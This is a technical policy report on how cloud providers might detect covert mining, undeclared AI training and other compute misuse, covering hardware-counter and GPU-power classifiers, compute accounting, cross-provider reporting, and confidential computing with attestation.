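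The 2019 detector by Gangwal and colleagues relies on hardware performance counters. A mining program constantly repeats the same few operations, and the mix of operations depends on the type of puzzle. Some counts therefore rise much faster than others, in a pattern that identifies the puzzle. On each of two laptops, the researchers ran programs for 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 other demanding tasks, including video encoding, a Skype call, a computer game and a simulation of molecules. They recorded each one 50 times, for 1,100 samples per laptop. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and captured the counts for 28 kinds of event ten times a second.

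They used 90 per cent of the samples to train a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on the rest. Over ten repetitions, the classifier distinguished mining from other work with 100 per cent accuracy on one laptop and 99.9 per cent on the other. Five-second samples worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The classifier also recognised Bitcoin mining programs that were not in its training data, with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, because different programs have to solve the same puzzle.

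Half of the samples in this experiment were miners, but very few programs in a cloud are. If 100 of a million programs were miners and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for at most 100 correct ones. The profile of a puzzle on one processor was useless on a different model, so a provider would need recordings for every type it rents out. The tests covered only mining on ordinary processors, with one program measured at a time, and none of the 11 other tasks involved running a neural network. According to the paper, a miner could probably disguise its pattern, but only by mining more slowly and earning less.

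Other detectors measure the hardware from outside. MagTracer (Xiao et al., 2023) looks for the magnetic traces of mining on GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites it as a precedent for recognising AI work from a chip's power supply. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) cite the 2019 classifier as a close relative of their detector for AI training, which they tested partly against mining.

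*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a more recent detector for Linux machines in the cloud, monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. One neural network examines a compact summary of the calls on the whole machine. If the machine looks suspicious, a second network examines individual programs to find the miner, which an administrator can then shut down. The system was tested on 123 real samples of mining malware and used on average 0.06 per cent of a machine's processor time.

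Its scores are lower than the 2019 scores, but the test was harder. The first stage achieved an F1 score of 96.12 per cent and the second 92.26 per cent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of miners that the system catches. If the two shares were equal in the second stage, about one alarm in 13 would be false and the system would miss about one miner in 13. Some of the miners in the study were designed to avoid detection, and processor load alone could not separate the study's miners from ordinary server programs. The samples came from a 2022 threat report, so the test does not measure how well the system would handle newer malware.

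Both this system and the 2019 classifier read their signals through the machine's operating system. On a plain virtual machine, the customer would have to install these tools. A provider that manages the operating system, or already runs a security sensor there, could install them itself.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many miners these methods miss in practice. Park and colleagues mention one miner, WatchDog, that ran for two years before anyone detected it. Mining is easier to detect than most misuse, but providers may not catch most of it.

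### What carries over to AI misuse

Mining suits this kind of detection because running the program is usually itself the violation. If an unapproved miner is running on AWS, either the customer or an intruder has broken the terms. By contrast, an open-weight model on a rented GPU is usually used for legitimate work.

| Signal | Covert mining | Harmful inference |
|---|---|---|
| Known files in memory or on disk | Identify a program that normally needs permission | Identify a model that many honest customers also use |
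| Hardware counters | Identify the type of puzzle | May show that a model is running, but not what it writes |
| Known destinations | Mining pools | No equivalent, though some related crimes have them |
| Sudden spending | Reveals a stolen account | Reveals a stolen account, but seldom a small job on the offender's own account |

A provider could easily adapt the file check to AI models. Anyone can compute hashes of an open-weight model's files, and a provider could look for these in its customers' memory or on their disks to learn which customers run which models. That could be useful after a complaint, but on its own it would mostly produce a list of popular software. A match would mean more for a model built specifically for abuse, such as one adapted to make sexual images of children, because honest customers have no reason to hold it. Any list of hashes would be incomplete, since many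 customers adapt models with their own data, which changes the files.

The pattern rules and the counters are less useful for detecting AI misuse. They work for mining because each puzzle requires its own sequence of operations. A language model performs almost the same sequence whether it writes a real letter from a bank or a fake one.

A hypervisor that can search a machine's memory for mining software could in principle search it for prompts too. The provider would have to find the prompts among many gigabytes of data, some of it in the GPU's own memory, and then judge them with classifiers like those on a managed service. Privacy is a larger obstacle, because Google can match mining software by its hash without anyone learning what the customer is working on, but a search for harmful prompts would require the provider to read every customer's prompts. Customers who rent machines to keep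 their data private would probably object, and some would move to machines with encrypted memory.

Lists of known destinations are of little use for detecting inference, because a downloaded model can run without contacting outside servers. They can help detect other parts of a crime that uses the model. AWS's GuardDuty has alerts for machines that contact servers known to control malware, and for machines that communicate through the traditional email port for the first time. The second alert might catch the phishing gang if it sent its emails directly from the rented machine, but GuardDuty's alerts, like Google's warnings, go to the account holder.

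Of the signals used to find covert mining, a sudden rise in spending carries over best to AI misuse, provided that the account is stolen. The bill rises whether the thief mines coins or generates images, so a provider may stop AI misuse without learning that a model was involved. The signal is much less useful when offenders pay for the machines themselves. Miners earn more with every extra machine and hour, so they have reason to rent as many as possible, whereas the gang's eight-hour job on one GPU would cost about $25 at $3 an hour.

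Cost Anomaly Detection, AWS's billing alarm tool, does not cover other companies' models that AWS bills as marketplace purchases, including Anthropic's Claude models on the managed service Bedrock. If thieves used stolen AWS credentials to run up a large Claude bill, the tool would not warn the account owner. To get a warning, the owner would need to have set a spending limit in AWS's separate budgeting tool.

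## Telling training from other work by hardware measurements

Just as some mining detectors recognise a puzzle from processor counters, a provider may be able to recognise AI training from a GPU's power draw. This matters to regulators because some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in the EU's AI Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A cloud provider could do some of the checking, since it can take hardware readings without opening the customer's files.

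### Why training and inference leave different traces

A language model contains billions of parameters arranged in layers. In a forward pass, text goes through the layers in order and the model predicts the next token. Inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. In the parameter update that follows, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats these steps with the next batch of text.

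The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. A forward pass needs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so for a model with 10 billion parameters:

forward pass: 2 × 10 billion = 20 billion calculations per token

backward pass: 4 × 10 billion = 40 billion calculations per token

Training on a token therefore takes about 60 billion calculations, compared with 20 billion for reading it during inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use also differs by a factor of about three, and that a developer cannot remove this difference without skipping the step that updates the parameters.

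The parameter update needs little arithmetic. The chip spends most of this phase moving parameters in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly before the next forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this phase contributed most to making training recognisable. When many GPUs train one model together, they also exchange results at regular points in each step, so the traffic between them follows a repeating pattern.

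Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Prefill is easier to mistake for training because both involve heavy calculation. Some training also contains a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and a program scores them before the model's parameters change.

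Researchers train classifiers on these patterns much as they trained the mining detectors, with recordings of jobs whose type they know.

### Readings built into the GPU

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark for this work. The researchers ran well-known neural networks on a research cluster and labelled 3,430 jobs by hand. Each test sample covered about 60 seconds of seven GPU readings: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was free and in use, two temperatures, and power draw. The task was to identify from these readings which of 26 network designs was running.

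The best result was 93.02 per cent, from a random forest that used a minute of readings from the middle of each job and reduced each sample to 28 numbers describing how the readings varied together. On the first minute, the same method reached only 81.8 per cent, possibly because most jobs start by loading and preparing data.

Every job that Tang and colleagues labelled in this benchmark was AI training, so their results cannot show that a classifier can separate AI from other computing, though Rahman and Tajdari cite the benchmark as evidence of that. The results do show that a few crude readings can reveal the type of network a customer is training, which may be a trade secret.

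Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could detect when a GPU was training a model. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

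NVIDIA's standard management software supplied nine readings once a second: processor use, memory use, the amount of memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Collecting them did not measurably slow the job. A detailed profiling tool used in an earlier study gives more information but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, so no provider could run it continuously on paying customers' machines.

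The classifier was a random forest of 400 trees that took in 30 seconds of readings at a time. Its inputs included average power, the regularity of the signal over time, the energy used so far, and the relationship between power and memory use. It classified 98.2 per cent of samples correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training samples (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other samples (its false-positive rate). Five-second samples worked almost as well.

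Unlike the 2019 mining classifier, which needed new recordings for every type of processor, this one worked well on new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on ordinary jobs was above 99 per cent every time. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so a provider would want recordings from several kinds of data-centre hardware, which a large provider already has.

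Most of this assumes that customers are not trying to hide anything. Detection falls when they disguise their work, and the classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the hardest cases, which were new to it. Ansari, writing two months before this experiment appeared, rated workload classification as ready to deploy where customers cooperate but in need of further engineering where they do not.

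### Why most alarms would be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62 per cent of the runs were training, and about 97 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct. As with covert miners, the cases that a provider is looking for would be far rarer. Suppose customers must declare their training runs, and the provider checks 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something else. Ten of them are in fact training:

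10 × 98.9% ≈ 10 correct alarms

9,990 × 3.06% ≈ 306 false alarms

10 ÷ (10 + 306) ≈ 3%

So about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct. To find ten customers who had done something wrong, the provider would have to question more than 300 who had not, or report everyone flagged to a regulator. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, a thirtieth of the measured rate.

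This calculation treats each job as a single test, but the published rates are for 30-second samples. An hour contains 120 samples, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, an innocent job would produce three or four false alarms an hour if the errors were spread evenly. A provider that acted on every alarm would soon be investigating nearly everyone. It could instead wait until most of the samples over several minutes or hours looked like training. That would remove stray errors, but it would still flag a legitimate job that resembles training throughout.

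The classifier gives a probability rather than a yes or no, so the provider can also choose how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud provider to set a high threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers, while a regulator searching one facility for secret training would accept more false alarms so as not to miss any. A provider that reports to a regulator would have to settle this difference before turning the system on.

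### Measuring the current from outside

The nine readings reach the classifier through software, so the results hold only if that software reports them accurately. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. That assumption fits a service where the provider manages the operating system and drivers, but not the purest form of bare metal, where the provider would be relying on readings from the customer's own system.

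For customers with that much control, Rahman and Tajdari call for readings that no one can alter as they leave the chip, digital signatures on the messages that carry them, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine. The chip maker would have to provide most of these protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) assumes instead that neither the GPU nor the machine around it can be trusted. It proposes running measurement tasks on the GPU and watching their timing, which shifts when other work competes for the chip. The paper presents these signals as a complement to other checks. They indicate more directly that a GPU is in use than what it is being used for.

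Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's activity without using its software. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The probe senses the magnetic field of the current, which rises and falls with the chip's work, and they sampled it 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open-weight models of 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 conditions without AI, including an idle chip.

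Their classifier first decides whether the work is AI and, if so, whether it is training or inference. It ignores the absolute strength of the signal and relies mostly on its frequencies, meaning how quickly the current rises and falls. On models absent from its training data, it was 97 per cent accurate across the three classes. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20,000 cycles a second, and keeping only one in every 256 measurements made little difference, so a provider could probably use much cheaper equipment.

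An external probe needs physical access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp see this as a burden because a regulator would have to send people to the site and probably keep them there. A cloud provider already owns the machines and employs the technicians. It would still have to fit, protect and calibrate probes across thousands of GPUs, and the experiment covered only one GPU.

Power measurements are cheaper but less informative. Ansari gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is a steady 150 kilowatts, which would show up clearly on a building's electricity meter. Climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can also draw heavy power for long periods, so the meter alone cannot identify training. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power, and recommended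 that researchers establish one before regulators base decisions on such detection.

### Checking a job against its declaration

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that learns the customer's declared workload, rather than what training looks like, and flags everything else. It needs no examples of forbidden work, and work that merely looks unlike training will not pass.

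The experiment also used a current probe on one H200, but recorded for much longer, 23.4 hours. The chip ran a small model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was prefill, decode and idle time. From recordings of this work, the program learned the normal range of 25 features of the signal, such as how its strength varied over time, and then scored how unusual each five-second window was. Kimpson set the alarm level on separate recordings of declared work, so that about 5 per cent of their windows would exceed it.

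The monitor raised an alarm once three of five consecutive windows had exceeded the level, and ended it after five normal ones. On the day of the main test, work declared as inference contained hidden episodes of training that lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 that Kimpson scored. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, which was possible because the windows overlapped, each starting one second after the last.

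The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That looks very good, but for about 8.4 of those hours the chip was idle, and the only alarm came then. Declared inference accounted for just 28 minutes. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would be a lot in a large data centre:

1,000 GPUs ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 114 alarms an hour

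Real alarms might come from many GPUs at once, and a provider could combine them, but no one has tested the method on more than one chip.

Kimpson also ran a conventional classifier, trained on labelled examples from the same GPU. It caught the same 188 episodes but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two classifiers that were highly accurate on their own data but did worse on Kimpson's recordings. The one trained to withstand disguise labelled every window of prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of prefill but was worse at finding hidden training. The comparison is not entirely fair to them, because Kimpson's model was far smaller than theirs and the equipment differed somewhat, but the workloads of a provider's customers would also differ from the test data.

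The weakness of the declaration method is the reference, the set of recordings that defines normal work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it, which an inspector would notice quickly. A mistake in one trial was harder to spot. The detector learned only from decode, but Kimpson included idle time when setting the alarm level. Idle time looked so unlike decode that the level rose above the scores for training too. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Tampering with the reference can cause the same failure.

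Kimpson therefore recommends that the inspector supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and occasionally test the monitor by running known training. The advice to record over several days comes from a small side experiment. With a reference taken from a few minutes of decode, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the decode recorded on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. The test training must resemble the work the inspector is worried about, because a weakened monitor can still catch the most obvious training.

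An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU did something its customer had not declared. The alarm went off almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions rather than an accusation. The approach might suit an AI company that has agreed to inspections and runs a few stable jobs. But an ordinary cloud customer changes its software every week and has never promised to declare each job, so nearly everything it did would count as an anomaly.

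### Counting calculations

Compute accounting needs no classifier, only the number of chips, their peak speed, the time rented and the share of the peak achieved. Take a customer who rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and uses them at 40 per cent of peak. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion calculations a second, the total is:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations

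The total of about 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the former US one. At $3 per chip per hour, the customer would pay about $2.2 million. The provider can take three of the four numbers in the calculation from its billing records, but has to measure or guess the share of peak performance the chips reached. If that share were 20 per cent, the number of operations would be half as large.

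Chips could eventually measure their own use. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Ansari notes that NVIDIA designed them for finding faults and that software can access them, so they are weak evidence when a customer wants to deceive. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that meters its use reliably, and that this hardware would need another four years to spread widely enough.

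A provider cannot identify a job from its total number of calculations alone, even if the total is exact. On the rough figures used earlier, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 600 billion calculations per token, so 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would cover about 1.7 trillion tokens of training text. The same number would also cover about 5 trillion tokens of inference, or hundreds of small experiments. Classification can narrow down which of these the customer ran.

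Using the two methods in that order also reduces false alarms, because the provider can use billing records to set aside every customer too small to matter and run the classifier only on the rest. The figures in the table are based on Rahman and Tajdari's error rates and the assumption that all ten undeclared training runs are among the largest jobs.

| Jobs the provider checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
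|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| The 1,000 largest | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| The 200 largest | 10 | 6 | 63% |

A provider could investigate 16 large customers properly, and probably knows most of them already. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a similar filter. The provider would check each job against thresholds for total calculations, calculations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. Jobs above all three would count as training, jobs above one or two would need a closer look as possible training, and jobs below all three would pass.

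One proposal sets the threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> total calculations, while the law requires developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. The customer with 1,000 chips would just reach the lower figure. The argument for accepting extra false alarms is that few companies can afford the most advanced training, so the cost of inspecting them should be manageable.

The filter would miss smaller training jobs, which can also matter. Ansari reports that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, that means at most 10<sup>23</sup>, which the same 1,000 chips would finish in about three days. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third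 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> calculations today might take little more than 10<sup>24</sup> in two years.

### Training that involves several providers

If a customer splits a training run across several providers, each one sees only part of it. Each provider's bill may look ordinary even when the total looks large to a regulator.

Using several sites is not in itself suspicious. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that AI companies already train models across several data centres, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. The largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Researchers have also found ways for distant machines to exchange much less data while training a model together, although the models that independent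 groups made over ordinary internet connections were still weaker than others of similar size.

Seferis and Fist therefore propose that providers share records of large jobs with each other or report them to a central body. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and attach an identifier to each job instead of a legal name. The central body could then add up each customer's possible training jobs across providers and ask for an inspection if the combined amount or speed of calculation was too high. It would need billing data, traffic volumes and a reliable identity for each customer, but no code or training data.

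The proposal depends on having few providers to coordinate. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host the most advanced training. They admit that the harder problem is political, since the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Providers would also give information about their biggest customers to a body that serves their competitors too. The identifiers depend on reliable identity checks. If a reseller holds the account, the central body might add together the jobs of unrelated customers, or fail to connect two jobs by the same customer.

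Kryś and colleagues think detection will be difficult without shared records, and in 2025 they judged that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly. Seferis and Fist support their own proposal with reasoning about how training works, but have not tested it on real cloud records. They concede that it could fail if it became possible to train one advanced model across separate groups of machines with almost no communication between them. For now, a provider usually has to ask a customer what it is doing elsewhere.

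### What the type of job leaves out

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as "content-agnostic", meaning they contain nothing about the model, the data or the customer's code. They count this as a strength, because a provider could answer a regulator's question about training without reading anyone's files. But the provider also learns nothing about what the training is for. The readings would be much the same whether a hospital trained a model on X-rays or a criminal group trained one of the same design and size on forged documents.

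Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and parameters, and others in which users' text was reconstructed from how some models direct each token to different parts of the network. A provider that used such techniques on its customers would be reading their content, so it would face the same objections as one that searched their machines' memory for prompts. It would probably also get a less reliable copy.

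Much AI misuse consists of crimes that need little computing power, and even perfect classification does little to help providers detect them. Someone who adapts an image model to produce sexual pictures of children may need only a short training run on one GPU. The classifier might correctly label the run as training, but the provider would see the same label on the accounts of students and hobbyists who adapt image models to draw in a favourite style.

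Harmful inference is even harder to detect, because it looks like harmless inference and these systems, built to find training, clear both. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would most likely report, correctly, that the phishing gang's rented GPU was not being used for training.

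## Rented machines that hide their memory from the provider

On an ordinary rented machine, the provider could usually read the customer's memory but has promised not to. For customers who want more than a promise, confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while programs use it. NVIDIA brought this to AI chips with the H100. The same hardware can sign statements about a job, which a customer could show to a provider or regulator.

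### How the protection works

On the CPU, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and a similar AMD technology create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine, but it can read the machine's memory only in encrypted form.

A GPU is a separate chip, and data reach it over a connection the provider controls. NVIDIA publishes few details of how it protects that connection, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the H100's design by watching its software run. When the confidential virtual machine starts, its NVIDIA driver and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys for the traffic between them. To send a prompt to the GPU, the software encrypts it and leaves it in a shared area of ordinary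 memory. The GPU collects the encrypted prompt and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. The answer returns the same way.

The GPU also blocks most requests from the host for its control registers, which hold settings and status information. When Gu and colleagues scanned all the register addresses on an H100, 7.94 per cent returned a value in normal mode. In confidential mode, only 0.02 per cent (1,042 addresses) did, and NVIDIA has not documented what these are for.

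The H100 does not encrypt its memory and relies on the chip's internal barriers to protect it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves its direct links to other GPUs unprotected, while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links. At the time, only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered full production versions of H100 machines that hide their memory from the provider.

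A customer needs some way to tell a protected machine from one that imitates it. Attestation serves this purpose, in four steps:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture.
2. The GPU produces a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs it with a second key derived from the first.
3. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine confirms that the signature leads back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not withdrawn the chip's certificates.
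4. The program compares the hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The processor supplies a similar signed report on the software the virtual machine started with. A careful customer sends its model and data only after both reports pass.

The customer then has to trust the cloud provider less, but has to trust the chip makers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that an attestation is only as strong as the protection behind it and only useful if the list of approved values is up to date. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws researchers have found in Intel's and AMD's protections, which the companies have to fix with updates. They also don't consider attackers who open up the chip. Because the provider owns the chip, the protection works better against its administrators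 than against a provider willing to attack the chip with laboratory equipment.

### What the provider can still see

| Signal | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and bill | Visible | Visible |
| Volume and destination of network traffic | Visible | Visible |
| Power draw | Visible | Visible at the cable or the rack |
| Memory of the virtual machine | Readable from the hypervisor | Encrypted |
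| Data passing to and from the GPU | Readable | Encrypted, but timing gives hints about size |
| GPU control registers | Partly readable | Almost all hidden |

Some information remains visible to the provider by accident. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's software encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, including the status of each command. Larger transfers also take measurably longer, so timing can indicate their size. They reported these leaks to NVIDIA and recommended fixes, so a provider would be unwise to rely on them for monitoring.

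Power readings are more likely to remain useful. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off and found that it did not increase energy use. A current probe on the power cable should therefore still work. The classifiers might need new recordings, though, because in one test with unadapted software, the protected GPU spent more time waiting for data and drew 543 watts instead of 687.

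The readings that the training classifiers used from NVIDIA's management software are harder for the provider to get. The GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the provider would probably have to ask the customer for these readings. NVIDIA also disables its detailed profiling tools in confidential mode to stop them leaking protected data.

The provider mainly loses the ability to scan memory for mining software or for a model built to make abusive images. It also loses the chance to inspect the machine after a complaint. Customers normally encrypt their disks and network traffic on such machines, so without the keys the provider would learn little, even under a contract that lets it read customer data, as CoreWeave's standard terms do.

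Confidential computing has little effect on the other methods, because compute accounting, lists of mining pools and spending alerts do not depend on reading memory. The phishing gang would gain almost nothing from it, because nobody was reading the memory of the gang's rented machine. The provider can still cut off an account, since the protection does not guarantee that the machine will keep running.

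The main managed AI services also lack this protection. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's service for Gemini and partner models nor Amazon Bedrock offers customers protected inference through its interface. The provider's abuse classifiers can still read prompts sent to these services.

### AWS's approach

AWS also describes its Nitro System as confidential computing, but Nitro relies on removing the provider's access rather than on encrypting memory. It consists of AWS's own control cards, a security chip and a hypervisor. AWS says that no person or system can log in to the host servers or read a customer's memory. The design covers every virtual machine built on Nitro, and AWS says that customers do not have to change their programs.

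If that is right, AWS would have to rebuild its system to scan memory from the hypervisor, as Google does. That would fit with AWS's need to put a program inside the customer's machine to detect mining software as it runs.

Because customers have to trust AWS's account of its own design, AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review the architecture, with a focus on AWS's claims about the interfaces that control the system. NCC Group announced the result in May 2023 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). In a slide presentation, AWS (2026) says that the review affirmed all of its security claims and that AWS has written the limits on staff access into its service terms. The review was independent in that another company did it, but AWS paid for it and chose the claims. It also examined the design rather than the software on each server today.

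AWS has since used formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification, on parts of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which helps keep customers' machines apart. AWS calls this a starting point and plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs. This would give customers better evidence, but AWS would still write the software and run the servers. By contrast, if a provider altered the firmware on a confidential H100, it should fail a check that relies on NVIDIA's signatures.

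### Why honest customers want it

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) warns that without the protection, a compromised hypervisor could read the data passing between processor and GPU, including the model itself. A company that has spent millions of dollars on training may not want its parameters readable in another firm's data centre, particularly if that firm also sells AI. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by monitoring the connections inside a computer.

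A hospital has similar worries about patient records. Its contract may forbid the provider's staff to look at them, but that would not stop a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor. Confidential computing can also help organisations that do not trust each other. For example, several hospitals could train one model on their combined records without seeing each other's records or showing any to the cloud provider.

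Hospitals, banks and AI companies would use the same encrypted-memory machines as a criminal hiding their activity, so a provider that treated encrypted memory as a sign of misuse would mostly suspect legitimate customers.

### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid tested servers with up to eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, from the Blackwell generation. With well-tuned software, protected inference was about 1 to 3 per cent slower than unprotected inference. With standard software, it was often 30 to 40 per cent slower.

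Most of that difference comes from the number of separate commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common program for running language models sent about 185 commands for every round of tokens:

185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A round took 4.5 milliseconds without the protection and 6.8 with it, so output fell by a third. In a synthetic test, combining all the commands of a round into one package cut the added time to 4 per cent.

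Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the chips constantly exchange results and have to encrypt them. A 30-day run would take three to five days longer. The tests covered a single server, so the slowdown for a run across thousands of GPUs remains unmeasured. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests that it would benefit from low figures, though they say that NVIDIA has reported similar ones for inference. They assumed that the protection was secure.

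### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Attestation normally reassures the customer about the provider's machine, but a customer can also use it to prove something about its own job. The ordinary report covers only the software that the machine started with, so the customer includes a measuring program in that software. The program computes hashes of, for example, the model, the prompt and the answer, and the hardware includes them in its signed report. Someone who knows the hash of an approved model can then confirm that the customer used that model, without seeing the prompt.

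Researchers have shown that this works for several kinds of fact. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proved a hidden model's score on a hidden test. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, a sealed compartment on an AWS machine. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the model, the test and the score. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

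The prototype was slow because AWS's enclaves ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a GPU, so it cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline cost multiple of 21.7 matches its price for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

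A customer can also prove that it used a particular safety filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a public filter in an AWS enclave with an AI agent, so that the agent's answers had to pass through the filter. They then tampered with the filter, the signed report or the answer 210 times, and the check detected the tampering every time. The system took 34 per cent longer on average, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough.

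The proof shows that the filter ran, but not that the answer was safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test. The filter's code is public because users have to know which filter they are checking for, so a dishonest developer can study it too.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to training, using Intel's protection and an H100. The system can prove that a given model came from a given set of training data without revealing either. Training programs often read records in random order, which changes an ordinary hash, so the system uses a type of hash that gives the same result in any order but still reveals whether someone has swapped records around. The proofs added less than 11 per cent to the overhead of common operations, beyond that of confidential computing itself.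 When the system analysed a large collection of books directly from disk, hashing each record raised the time from about 5.5 hours to 9.6.

Older GPUs without the protection may also be usable. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to prove that training followed a privacy rule. A protected CPU sends the heavy computation to an unprotected GPU, then recalculates a random sample of the results to check them.

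Proving how much computation went into a model is further off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that a developer's own figures are not enough, because the developer could claim to spend 80 per cent of its data centre's capacity on inference while using all of it for one training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a separate processor beside each AI chip to attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts back to the start of training would give the total computation used for the finished model. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of such counters.

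Even the simpler proofs are not yet routine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that proving a company had deployed the same model it tested was one to four years away, and said it was unclear whether existing chips were secure enough. In April 2026 Ansari still judged that attestation of AI jobs for regulators needed research, partly because the H100's protection did not cover several GPUs working together. The tests on eight B200s have since partly answered that objection, but the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

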